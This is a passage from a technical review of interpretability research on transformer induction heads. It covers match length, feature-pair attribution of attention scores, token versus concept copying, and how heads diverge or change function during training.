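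$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,\text{car} + \tfrac{3}{4}\,\text{blue}$$

and the key at "stops" is the same with "red" in place of "blue". If the query at the last "car" uses the same weights, it is identical to the key at "turns". The induction head compares the normalised vectors, so only a full match gets the maximum score of 1. Multiplying the scores by a large constant before the softmax then concentrates nearly all the attention on full matches.

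However, the key and the query need slightly different windows. The key at a position covers the $k$ tokens before it, while the query covers the current token and the $k-1$ tokens before it. The constructions discussed in the paper differ in how they obtain these two windows.

| Attention layers | Heads in each layer | How the model obtains the key and query windows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $k$, then 1 | A separate head copies each of the $k$ earlier tokens |
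| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Heads in successive layers encode the two windows |
| 2 | 2, then 1 | Two heads in the first layer encode one window each |
| 2 | 1, then 1 | One head encodes the key window, and an MLP converts it into the query window |

In the smallest design, the MLP isolates the oldest token in the key window, removes it and adds the current token. A model with only one attention layer would have to be exponentially wider than a two-layer model to perform induction, even when $k = 1$.

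These proofs show what a transformer could compute with suitable weights, but training may not find those weights. The paper's proof about training covers only one-token matches, in a simplified model whose parts train in two separate stages. But the paper also describes an experiment that trained a two-layer model with one head per layer on sequences with $k = 3$. As in the construction, the first head attended to the three preceding tokens, with the most weight on the oldest, and ignored everything before them.

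An earlier experiment seems to show the opposite. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), attention-only models with three heads per layer learned in stages, predicting first from the overall frequency of each token, then from one-token matches and finally from two-token matches. Models with a single head per layer never did better than one-token matching. This may be because they had no MLP, which the smallest design needs to produce the query.

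Trained models may also use more heads than the proofs require because one head can't easily pick out a token at an exact distance. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Performance–Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers*, analysed a single layer that has to output the sum of the four preceding tokens, which resembles the work of the first layer in an n-gram match. In their analysis, a group of heads extracts each token, and the error falls as the group grows. But if the total width is fixed, adding heads makes each one narrower, so it preserves less of each token. For a width of 256 and tokens represented by 8 numbers, they calculated that the best choice was eight heads per token with 8 dimensions each, or 32 heads in all, which matched the result of an experiment.

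### One head can use both short and long matches

A single head can match both short and long prefixes. In the small transformers that D'Angelo and colleagues trained, with $k = 2$ and a vocabulary of five tokens, one second-layer head used full and partial matches together. Its attention to each position was roughly proportional to $e^{s_{ij}}$, where $s_{ij}$ is the score defined earlier. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are very large, the head attends only to full matches whenever there are any. With smaller values, it also attends to positions where only one of the two tokens matches.

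Partial matches are useful because full ones are scarce. Five tokens form 25 possible pairs, so each pair appears only two or three times on average in a sequence of 64 tokens, which is too few to estimate the probabilities of the five possible next tokens well. When D'Angelo and colleagues set the weights by hand so that the head counted only full matches, its predictions were poor on short sequences. The trained models spread their attention over partial matches and came close to the best possible predictions.

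How much a model relied on partial matches depended on the data. In one version of the task, the next-token probabilities after one pair of tokens were unrelated to those after any other pair. Models with a start token then attended to it and to full matches, which has the same effect as adding a small constant to every count. In the other version, pairs that ended in the same token had similar continuations, and models still used partial matches even with a start token. They also gave more weight to a match on the most recent token than to a match on the older one. Natural language is more like the second version, since what follows "red car" is a reasonable guide to what follows "blue car".

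The first head in the $k = 3$ experiment from *What One Cannot, Two Can* did the opposite, putting the most weight on the oldest token. That model was trained on unrelated contexts, where a partial match carries no information about the full one, so the order of the weights matters much less as long as the full match scores highest.

If one head can combine short and long matches, a model doesn't strictly need a separate head for each. It also raises the possibility that 5.1 and 5.5 follow the same graded rule and differ only in how easily they respond. Suppose that the first token, where induction heads attend when they find no match, has a fixed score $c$ and that the text contains only one candidate, with score $s$. If all other positions score low enough to ignore, the candidate gets a share of the attention equal to

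$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + e^{c}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c - s}}$$

Two heads could have the same matching weights, $\beta_1 = 8$ and $\beta_2 = 2$, and differ only in the score of the first token. A one-token match would then score 8 and a two-token match would score 10 in both heads.

| Score of the first token | Attention after a one-token match | Attention after a two-token match |
|---|---|---|
| $c = 9$ | 0.27 | 0.73 |
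| $c = 7$ | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The head with $c = 9$ looks like 5.1, and the head with $c = 7$ looks like 5.5. These values are invented, so a match with the measured scores doesn't show that GPT-2 Small works this way. But they show that a single number can produce an apparently sharp difference between two heads. Lowering 5.1's attention score for the first token would test this explanation. If it is right, 5.1 should then respond to one-token matches, much as 5.5 does. If 5.1 instead compares tokens in a different way, its attention should mostly spread over unrelated positions.

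Attending to the first token also lets a head's output depend on the length of the match. A head that always put all its attention on the best match would copy just as strongly after one matching token as after four. In GPT-2 Small, head 5.5 contributes directly to the correct token's logit by about the same amount however many tokens match, while head 5.1 contributes much more once two tokens match. Together, they raise that logit most when the match is long and the prediction is more likely to be right.

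## Which features decide where an induction head looks?

Kissane and colleagues measured where heads 5.1 and 5.5 attend, but their tests don't show what in each head's input makes it attend there. An attention-output SAE can't show this either, because it describes only the head's output. Jermyn and colleagues, who also trained SAEs on attention outputs, point out this gap and say their biggest remaining question is why models attend where they do.

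An attention score depends on the residual stream vectors at two positions, the one the head attends from (the query side) and the one it attends to (the key side). Explaining the score therefore requires features for both.

### An attention score as a sum over pairs

Suppose an SAE for the residual stream just before an attention layer describes position $i$ as

$$x_i = \sum_a f_a(i)\,d_a + b + \varepsilon_i$$

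where $f_a(i)$ is the activation of feature $a$, $d_a$ is its decoder direction, $b$ is the decoder bias and $\varepsilon_i$ is the reconstruction error. A head's attention score is $s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$. Substituting the sum for both vectors and multiplying out gives

$$s_{ij} = \sum_a \sum_c f_a(i)\,f_c(j)\,M_{ac} + \text{terms with } b \text{ or } \varepsilon, \qquad M_{ac} = d_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K d_c$$

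The coefficient $M_{ac}$ depends only on the weights. It is large when the head tends to attend from positions with feature $a$ to positions with feature $c$. The activations depend on the text, and since most are zero, most pairs contribute nothing. A dictionary of 25,000 features allows 625 million pairs, but if 50 features are active at each position, only 2,500 pairs can contribute for any two positions.

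Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used this expansion on GPT-2 Small in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) later applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* and named it QK attribution. They calculate every term for a chosen pair of tokens and list the terms by size. Because they freeze the normalisation before the layer, the terms add up exactly to the score. Many recent models rotate queries and keys according to their positions, so the coefficients in those models depend on position too.

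For literal induction, the largest term should pair "current token is X" on the query side with "previous token was X" on the key side. In the kettle sentence, the head attends from the second "kettle" and has to prefer "boiled" to the first "kettle". Suppose the token features have strength 2 and a feature for texts about cooking has strength 1 everywhere. With invented coefficients, the scores could be:

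| Query feature | Key feature | Coefficient | Score of "boiled" | Score of the first "kettle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token is "kettle" | Previous token was "kettle" | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Text about cooking | Text about cooking | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 9 | 1 |

After the softmax, "boiled" gets about 3,000 times as much attention as the first "kettle". The cooking pair adds the same amount to both scores, so it doesn't change this ratio.

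Ge and colleagues found the expected pair of features in head 5.1. Their text contains "Video in WebM" and later "video in WebM", and the head attends from the second "Web" to the first "M". The feature pairs that contributed most to the attention score combined a "Web" feature with a feature for "the previous token was *Web*". Head 2.2, a previous-token head, supplied most of that second feature.

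They describe only pairs that involve "Web", although head 5.1 usually needs two matching tokens. This text has a second match, because "in" comes before "Web" both times. A smaller term for "in" may appear further down the list. The graded rule from the previous section would produce this pattern if the current token counted for much more than the one before it.

### SAEs on queries and keys

A researcher can also train SAEs directly on a head's query and key vectors, which contain only what the head has read from the residual stream. Farrell's *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads* describes a two-week project that did this for previous-token and induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model and in GPT-2 Small.

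In the two-layer model's previous-token head, almost every feature represented one position in the text. The query feature for each position had a large dot product with the key feature for the position before it (for example, 40 with 39). The head therefore finds the previous token mainly by matching positions rather than words. In head 4.11 of GPT-2 Small, each feature was spread over 10 to 20 positions, but the features together still reproduced the attention pattern reasonably well.

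The induction head in the two-layer model had features that fit the literal account. Its query features typically meant "I am X" and its key features "I follow X", where X was one common token or a group of related tokens, such as "city", "island", "state" and "county".

Farrell tested one feature of the head's keys, "I follow *D*", on a text that mentions "Mrs Dursley" and ends with "Mr D". The tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", so induction predicts "urs" next. The model gave "urs" a probability of 0.89, or 0.88 when the SAEs' reconstructions replaced the head's queries and keys. Removing the feature from the reconstruction lowered the probability to 0.008, while keeping only that feature gave 0.78. On repeated random tokens, subtracting the feature harmed induction on "D" much more than on other tokens. This is good evidence that the feature affects where the head attends,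 at least in this small model.

The SAEs were less sparse than these results might suggest. The key SAE for that head had 215 live features, of which 92 were active on average. For head 5.1 of GPT-2 Small, the query SAE used an average of 91 features to describe a vector of only 64 numbers. Farrell argues that this need not matter if one feature produces nearly all of the effect, as in the Dursley example. The GPT-2 Small SAEs also worked less well. Often, about 85% of the features for its heads were dead, and when reconstructions replaced the original queries and keys, head 5.1's attention to "urs" fell from 0.63 to 0.13.

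The original 0.63 is surprising because only "D" matches exactly. "Mrs" comes before the first "D" and "Mr" before the second. Kissane and colleagues' tests suggest that head 5.1 should give "urs" little attention after a one-token match. Perhaps "Mr" and "Mrs" are similar enough to work as a match for the head, but a single prompt can't establish this.

The project found no obvious difference between the features of heads 5.1 and 5.7. This is weak evidence about whether 5.1 and 5.5 differ, because 5.7 isn't on the usual list of induction heads. Two heads could also have the same kinds of features and still require matches of different lengths.

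### More than one reason to attend

In larger models, several feature pairs can contribute to the same attention score. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with a second "Aunt". They calculated which heads carried information from "Sally" to the prediction of "Sally", then broke those heads' attention scores down into contributions from feature pairs. The heads attended more strongly to names in general, and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular.

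To test this, the researchers scaled down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the calculation of these heads' attention scores. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The researchers had to change roughly 3–10% of all heads to get this result. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. The researchers suspect that later heads begin attending to "Sally" when the altered heads stop. If so, part of self-repair happens in the attention patterns, and ablations that freeze those patterns, as Olsson and colleagues' did, would miss it.

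The step that marks "Sally" as coming after "Aunt" also depended on the words themselves. In the heads responsible, the main feature pair was "first name" on the query side and "title before a name" on the key side. Kamath and colleagues left positional information out of this analysis, so these heads may also use position.

In a text about "Aunt Mary Sue" that ends with "Aunt Mary", the attention score came from two largely separate comparisons between features. The literal one matched "Mary" with "token after *Mary*", as in ordinary induction. The looser one matched two "name of an aunt or uncle" features. Mixed combinations, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contributed little.

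This suggests another way to use a longer context. "Mary" counts as an aunt's name here because "Aunt" comes before it, so the looser pair takes the preceding word into account without comparing it token by token. A head with such a pair could respond more strongly to "Aunt Mary" than to "Mary" alone, even if it had no information about the exact token two places back.

### Matching a sound instead of a word

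The rhyme-matching head in Claude 3.5 Haiku copies line breaks much the way a literal induction head copies words. To find out what it matches, Luger and colleagues expanded its attention score from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", using a dictionary of 10 million features.

| Step | Literal induction | The rhyme head at "gleam" |
|---|---|---|
| Query feature | Current token is X | "-ea" sound at the end of a line |
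| Key feature | Previous token was X | Line break after an "ee" sound |
| Feature copied | Current token is Y | Current token is a line break |
| Effect on the output | Predict Y | Predict a line break |

Only the match is looser, which supports the idea that matching and copying can vary separately. However, the evidence for this pair is an attribution on one example rather than an intervention. The head also does some ordinary induction. For example, at a later "I'm", it attends to the token after an earlier "I'm".

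Luger and colleagues report that early-layer induction heads in the model often copy after exact token matches, while those in the middle layers tend to match more loosely. Some match words across languages or words with opposite meanings. Others match kinship terms, such as "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another.

A likely reason is that the residual stream contains more to match on by the middle layers. Early heads can read little except the tokens, their positions and what a few layers have added. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) found that SAE features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 are most involved in the next layer's attention around the middle of the model. This is consistent with that explanation, but their measure isn't specific to induction heads.

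The change with depth also affects how researchers count induction heads. The usual induction score measures only attention to the token after an exact match, so it can miss a head that matches on meaning or sound. HeadVis, the tool that Luger and colleagues built, calculates the score on ordinary text instead of random tokens, but it can miss the same heads because the score still depends on repeated tokens.

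Attention patterns alone are hard to interpret in the middle layers because an earlier head may have added the relevant feature to an unrelated word. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a". The largest feature pair combined a feature for Ivory Coast with a feature for Zambia that an earlier head had written at "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. This wasn't an induction head, but the same difficulty applies to any head that reads the output of earlier heads.

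### How many pairs make one match?

The expansion splits literal matching into a separate pair for each token, so "Kettle" and "Web" each have their own. The SAE with the "board" feature split copying in much the same way.

Jermyn and colleagues tried to learn the pairs directly. They trained a set of query features and a set of key features to reproduce attention patterns, and allowed each query feature to interact with only one key feature. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many features the researchers added. Some matched surnames, syllables in words that start with C or K, or words for directions. But reproducing the patterns accurately required too many features to be active at once. The researchers suspect this was because they restricted each feature to one direction, and they have since turned to features with several directions.

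Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for such broader units without an SAE. They gave Llama 3.1-8B Instruct lists of nine objects in lettered boxes and asked, for example, which box held the jam. For a chosen kind of match, they calculated

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}]$$

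The averages are over many prompts, with other properties held as constant as possible, so $\Delta C$ shows which directions in the queries and keys the match uses. Matching by the object's name usually used 9 or 10 directions, and matching by its place in the list used 2 or 3. The researchers then swapped the name and place parts of the key vectors between the correct box and another one. Swapping both parts moved most of the attention to the wrong box, while swapping random parts of the same size had almost no effect.

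Finding the box that goes with "jam" is similar to induction, so a literal match may also be easier to describe as one unit with several directions than as thousands of pairs. The method can also measure how much of a score the chosen kinds of match don't explain. Its main weakness is that researchers must decide in advance which kinds to look for, so they would probably have missed the rhyme head unless they had already thought of rhyme.

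### From one example to a rule

QK attribution doesn't require such a guess, but it explains only one pair of tokens at a time. One head that Luger and colleagues studied attends between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The attributions paired a feature for "1" with features for three-digit endings, which suggests the head should work for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried all of these years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Neither the attributions nor the attention patterns they had examined revealed this limit.

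Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, try to turn feature pairs into general rules. They trained a separate SAE on the output of each head in GPT-2 Small and searched for pairs that predict when an output feature is active. For one feature, the rule was that "If" occurs earlier in the text and the current token is "then". They tested the rules on held-out examples. The rules worked less well in later layers and needed more pairs there. This is a problem for research on induction heads, because the usual ones in GPT-2 Small are all in layer 5 or later.

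SAE reconstruction errors also limit any such rule. If the query and key reconstructions each capture 90% of what the head reads, their product gives only 81% of the attention score. The rest comes from the error terms, which have no interpretation.

Even a complete list for one pair of tokens doesn't explain the attention between them, because the softmax compares their score with the scores of all other positions. A term that pairs a query feature with the key-side bias adds almost the same amount to every position's score, so it barely affects the pattern even if it tops the list. A strong feature pair at another position can draw attention away without appearing in the list. Friedman and colleagues found a feature that is active at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://". If "twitter" also appears, it draws attention away from "://" and the feature weakens. They tested other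 first-layer features by adding one to four copies of a distracting token, and on average activations fell further with each copy.

Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for every position, but they have no automatic way to find which competing terms matter. This makes heads 5.1 and 5.5 harder to explain, because the difference between them may lie in the score each gives the first token. In that case, their feature pairs at the token to be copied could be almost identical. A useful comparison would also expand both heads' scores at the first token, using texts with one-token and two-token matches.

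## How else do induction heads differ?

Two induction heads that need a match of the same length can still differ. One may copy whole words while the other copies fragments, or one may copy from the latest match and the other from the first. Heads may also respond differently to the surrounding text, and some stop doing induction before training ends. The evidence for these differences comes from different models and kinds of test, so some of them may be the same difference described in different ways.

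### Copying a token or copying a word

Llama 2 splits "windowpane" into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", so a head that copies one token at a time has to act three times to reproduce the word. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* proposes that models also have concept induction heads, which carry the meaning of the whole word at once. The term "dual-route" comes from a theory that people read both by sounding words out and by recognising them whole. People with deep dyslexia, who have lost the ability to sound words out, may read "canary" aloud as "parrot".

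The researchers looked for both kinds of head in four open models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their prompts began with random tokens followed by a word or name of several tokens, such as "w", "ax", "wing". The random tokens then appeared again, followed by "w", so that "ax" was due next. The researchers recorded each head's output at the last random token, just before the second "w". They then inserted it at the same position in a prompt whose first half contained other tokens and no "waxwing". A head that copies only the next token can't help here, because it would promote "w", which is already in the prompt. If the probability of "ax" rises, the head must have carried something about the rest of the word. The concept copying score is the average rise over 1,024 names and phrases:

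$$\text{concept score} = \text{average of } \big[P(c_2 \mid \text{patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{not patched})\big]$$

Here $c_2$ is the second token of the word. The token copying score uses the same procedure with random tokens in place of the word, and measures how much the probability of the first random token rises.

Few heads ranked high on both scores, which were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8B and negatively correlated in the other three models. A head could also raise $c_2$ by copying a list of arbitrary tokens rather than a word, so the researchers measured the rise for the second of several random tokens. The largest rise was at most a third of the largest for real words.

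However, single heads have tiny effects on this test. The top concept head in Llama-2-7B (head 14.1) scores 0.0011, or about a tenth of a percentage point, and the next head scores about a tenth as much. The exact ranking below the top head may therefore be unreliable.

Attention patterns support the distinction. When Llama-2-7B is about to repeat "windowpane", its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads attend to "ane", the word's last token. Earlier research had found that models tend to store the meaning of a multi-token word there. Across all the model's heads, the token score correlated with attention to the next token (0.63), and the concept score correlated with attention to the word's last token (0.44). A few heads show some of both patterns. Head 11.2, for instance, is the third-strongest token copier but also attends to "ane".

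To find out what the model uses each group for, the researchers replaced the outputs of the top-ranked heads with their averages. Each prompt listed ten words and then the same list in another form, such as an English translation, and the model had to supply the tenth item. The researchers left out pairs that began with the same token, so copying the first token could never give the right translation. In Llama-2-7B the results were:

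| Task | Without the top token heads | Without the top concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Hardly changes |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Hardly changes | Gets much worse |
| Copying English words | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |

The models can still copy English words after either ablation because the remaining route can copy them. With its top 32 token heads removed (about 3% of all its heads), Llama-2-7B began to paraphrase sentences it would normally have repeated exactly. For example, it changed "in many cases" to "many times" and dropped "not without pleasure". Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop in a shorter, equivalent form, but it was the only one of the four models whose rewritten code was still correct.

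The separation is less clean in Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B. Removing token heads also damaged translation in Pythia, and removing concept heads also damaged the copying of random tokens in OLMo. The researchers suggest that the two functions may be partly fused in Pythia because it trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others. The distinction is also weaker for single-token words, as one might expect, since the next token is then the whole word.

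A more serious doubt is that, in translation, removing the concept heads might have disrupted information about the task rather than the word. Translation requires both. Function vector heads carry the task information, and in both Llama models the top concept head is also the top function vector head by a large margin.

To address this, the researchers took the outputs of Llama-2-7B's top 80 concept heads from a prompt that translates "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into one that translates a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to produce the Chinese word for "child", so these heads had changed the word but not the language. When the researchers instead moved the outputs of function vector heads from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian one, the model kept the second prompt's word but gave it in English. This didn't work for every pair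 of prompts. Function vector heads from the Spanish–Italian prompt failed to switch the Japanese–Chinese prompt to Italian. Still, the two groups clearly carry different information, even though head 14.1 belongs to both.

In their summary of the work, the researchers also describe a test of what the OV circuits of concept heads read. They combined the value and output matrices of the top concept heads into one map and applied it to the last token of "cardinals". The result corresponded to words about sport, Catholicism or birds, depending on the prompt. A head that copied only the token would give the same result for every prompt.

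### Which match to copy from

If the text contains several matches of the same length, an induction head can copy from any of them. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) gave the open model Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row. They compared induction heads in layer 15 that they had identified by looking for attention patterns similar to those of one typical head.

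Head 1 attended mostly to the latest repetition and head 6 to the first, while head 4 divided its attention about equally among the repetitions. Head 7 also spread its attention over the repetitions, but it attended to the tokens around the one due next as well. As with 5.1 and 5.5 in GPT-2 Small, these differences must come from the heads' own weights.

In this test, these differences in attention have little effect on the prediction, because every repetition continues the same way. They would matter in a text like "The kettle boiled. The kettle whistled. The kettle", where a head that attends most to the latest match would promote "whistled", one that attends most to the first would promote "boiled", and one that attends equally to both would promote both. Saanum and Schulz measured only attention, and this test used only one phrase, so it is unclear how much these differences affect Qwen's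 predictions or whether they hold for other texts.

### Copying from a fixed distance

A head can also select which token to copy based on how far back it is. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Selective Induction Heads*, trained small attention-only transformers on artificial sequences in which each token depends on the one $k$ places earlier. The lag $k$ is constant within a sequence but varies between sequences. The transition probabilities between tokens are the same in every sequence, so the model can learn them in training, but it has to infer the lag from each new sequence.

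In principle, a head that matches several tokens at once could solve this too, but it would need far more data. With five possible tokens and lags of up to three, it would have to estimate the probability of each next token after each of 125 three-token contexts, which is much harder than comparing three possible lags.

The researchers worked out by hand how a three-layer transformer can make this comparison. At each position $i$, the first layer measures how well each lag explains the token $s_i$ that appeared there:

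$$\tilde{p}_{i,k} = \frac{P(s_{i-k} \to s_i)}{\sum_r P(s_{i-r} \to s_i)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all possible lags. Suppose the lag can be 1 or 2. If the token one place back leads to the current token with probability 0.6 and the token two places back with probability 0.2, the two lags score 0.75 and 0.25 at this position. The second layer collects these scores from the whole sequence. In the third layer, the selective induction head gives each lag a share of attention proportional to $e^{\beta \bar{p}_k}$, where $\bar{p}_k$ is the lag's average score and $\beta$ is a constant. If the averages are 0.6 and 0.4, the correct lag gets 88% of the attention with $\beta = 10$ and practically all of it with $\beta = 100$, the value in the researchers' construction. The head then copies the token that many places before the one to be predicted.

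The number of heads matters in the second layer. The first layer stores each score in a slot numbered by the position of the earlier token. With lags of 1, 2 and 3, it uses slots 9, 8 and 7 at position 10, and slots 8, 7 and 6 at position 9. Slot 8 therefore holds a score for lag 2 at position 10 and for lag 1 at position 9, so a head that averaged the two positions would mix evidence for different lags. One head can safely combine positions 10, 7 and 4, whose slots don't overlap. A second head can then take positions 9 and 6, and a third can take 8 and 5.

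The construction needs one head for each lag to use all the evidence. With five lags and a sequence of 128 tokens, a single head would use only about 25 of the 123 informative positions. When the researchers trained standard transformers on five lags, predictions improved as they added heads to the second layer, up to five. More heads did not help, because the model already did as well as a method that picks the most likely lag from the full sequence.

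With more lags, the model needs more of the second-layer heads that collect evidence, but one selective induction head in the third layer is enough for any number of lags. The result therefore doesn't explain why transformers have several induction heads. The rule for the number of second-layer heads isn't strict. For two lags, the researchers found a construction that needs only one. Trained models with fewer heads than the rule requires also did better than the one-head construction, apparently by packing evidence together in a way the researchers could not interpret.

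Selective heads are also induction heads only in a loose sense, because they never search for an earlier occurrence of the current token. They show that a transformer can learn to choose between rules for copying based on the text, but it is unclear whether language models contain anything similar. Lists and tables would be a natural place to look, since related items often occur in them at regular intervals.

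### Matches in the right context

Saanum and Schulz ran two further tests of whether the text around a match affects how Qwen's induction heads attend to it. First they shuffled the words in the third repetition of the Shakespeare phrase. This kept every word, but what followed each one no longer helped to predict the later repetitions. Heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to the shuffled copy. The test is less informative about heads 1 and 6, which attend most to the latest and first repetitions and so would have given the third little attention anyway.

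Saanum and Schulz then made three shuffled versions of the phrase and showed each three times in mixed order. A head that looked only at the current word would find it in all three versions and divide its attention among them. Most heads instead preferred earlier copies of the same version. Head 7 attended about equally to all versions at first and began to favour the matching one after three blocks. They think this change suggests a form of learning within the text, perhaps driven by prediction errors.

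A simpler explanation for much of this could be that some heads need longer matches. Shuffling a phrase breaks up most pairs of neighbouring words, so a two-word match usually picks out the right version. A head like 5.1 would ignore the shuffled copy and prefer the right version without learning anything along the way.

Head 7's change of behaviour may also have a simple cause. In Saanum and Schulz's example order (A, B, A, C, B, C, A, B, C), the first, second and fourth blocks have no earlier copy of the same version. In the second and fourth blocks, a head that accepts partial matches would find only partial matches and would spread its attention among them. A useful test would measure these heads' attention on random tokens with matches of one, two and three tokens. If heads 4 and 7 respond only to the longer matches, their behaviour could be explained without any further role for the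 wider context.

### Heads that diverge during training

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, tracked the heads of a two-layer attention-only transformer as it learned from ordinary text and code. They wanted a measure that would show heads becoming different without first having to work out what each one does.

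Their measure is based on how precisely the model needs a head's weights to be set. They change the weights of one head slightly and at random, keep the rest of the model as it was, and see how much the loss rises:

$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss after the changes} - \text{original loss}\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of text samples and $\beta$ sets how strongly the procedure favours changes that keep the loss low. A small learning coefficient means that many settings of the weights would do equally well, which Wang and colleagues interpret as the head doing something simple.

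The heads had similar values early in training and then diverged. The researchers grouped the heads by how their values changed over training, and the groups matched the heads' functions. Induction heads ended with low values, as one would expect if they follow a short rule, while heads that had memorised many common word combinations ended with high values.

The model had two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, with almost the same value at the end of training. But when Wang and colleagues calculated the loss only on computer code, the value for 1:6 was clearly higher. This suggested that 1:6 matters more for code, so they ablated each head to check. The predictions that worsened most without 1:6 involved punctuation and special characters more often than those that worsened most without 1:7. The heads also began to contribute to in-context learning at different times.

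This is some of the most direct evidence that two induction heads in the same layer can handle different parts of the data. But it comes from a small model without MLPs, and the ablation examples are the most extreme cases, which may exaggerate the difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true values of their measure for transformers, so they trust the ranking of the heads more than the numbers. The theory behind the measure assumes that the model has reached a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely partway through training.

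At training step 8,500, the induction heads helped to predict simple combinations of a few words, and only later began to do induction. This fits the suggestion by Elhage and colleagues that induction heads displace simpler heads.

### From induction to function vectors

Some heads learn induction first and later change function. Yin and Steinhardt traced this change in function vector heads, which they identify with a patching test. Each prompt gives ten examples of a task, such as words with their antonyms, followed by a new word. The researchers average a head's output over many such prompts. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, and replace the head's output with the average. The function vector score is how much this replacement raises the model's score for the correct answer, averaged over 37 tasks.

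Few heads score near the top for both induction and function vectors. In 7 of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But function vector heads do more induction than most heads, with induction scores around the 90th to 95th percentile in most models.

In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 in training, and function vector heads at about step 16,000. Many heads that became function vector heads first had induction scores as high as those of ordinary induction heads, and these scores fell as their function vector scores rose. Heads that ended as induction heads had low function vector scores throughout. The researchers had only eight snapshots of each model, so the timing is approximate.

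Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations. In the first, a head learns induction early because it is simpler, then replaces it with function vector behaviour, which is more useful for learning from examples. This fits the order in which the two behaviours appear during training, but some function vector heads never had high induction scores, so not every head needs to learn induction first.

The second explanation is that these heads are polysemantic and still do induction along with other things, which makes their attention patterns more varied and lowers their induction scores. This fits the ablations less well, because removing function vector heads with low induction scores still seriously harms few-shot learning. The induction test also uses repeated random tokens, with no task to perform, so a head that had only added a second function could still score well unless the two functions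 competed for the same weights. The first explanation therefore seems more likely. Yin and Steinhardt suggest a better test, removing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still develop.

The overlap also matters for a dispute about few-shot learning. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* reports that removing a few induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B lowered performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%, to nearly random. On language tasks, removing them eliminated most of the benefit of examples. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such findings partly to heads with both functions, an overlap their own ablations controlled for. This explanation is plausible for the language tasks, but abstract patterns may depend more directly on repetition, so induction heads could well matter there in their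 own right.

### Are these all separate differences?

| What differs | Where researchers found it | Type of evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a token or a word's meaning | Four models of about 7–8 billion parameters | Patching, ablation | Less clear in Pythia and OLMo |
| Preferring the first match, the latest or all | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Attention | One phrase, no test of predictions |
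| Choosing between distances | Small transformers trained on artificial sequences | Construction, training | One selective head is enough |
| Ignoring matches in the wrong context | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Attention | May just be a need for longer matches |
| Importance for code | Two-layer attention-only model | Changing weights, ablation | Small model, uncertain measure |
| Staying an induction head or becoming a function vector head | Seven Pythia models | Scores during training | No test of whether induction is necessary |

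Sensitivity to context is the difference most likely to be match length under another name, because match length could explain most of the results in Qwen. Match length could also explain the difference between heads 1:6 and 1:7. Code often repeats long exact sequences, so a head that needs a longer match might be especially useful there. Wang and colleagues' results can't distinguish this explanation from a preference for copying punctuation.

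Concept induction may overlap with the looser matching that Luger and colleagues found in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Concept induction concerns what a head copies, while looser matching concerns how the head finds it, but it would make sense for a head that matches words across languages to copy their meaning rather than their spelling. The translation head that Olsson and colleagues described in 2022 looks like an example, because later layers probably have to turn its output into a word. The heads described in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024), a study of InternLM2-1.8B, may also be examples, since they encode grammatical and semantic relations between words.

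The two accounts of heads that change function during training may also describe the same process. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* reports that some of OLMo-2-7B's top concept heads copied single tokens earlier in training, much as Yin and Steinhardt's function vector heads first did induction. Perhaps many heads start by copying single tokens and later do something more abstract, which differs from head to head. But the pattern for concept heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9B, and all of Yin and Steinhardt's evidence about training comes from Pythia models.

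A head's preference for the first or latest match is harder to explain by other differences between heads. Well into the seventh repetition of a phrase, all six earlier copies have a long exact match and the same word to copy. Neither match length nor what is copied can therefore explain why head 1 attends to the latest copy and head 6 to the first.

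## What do induction heads pass to later heads?

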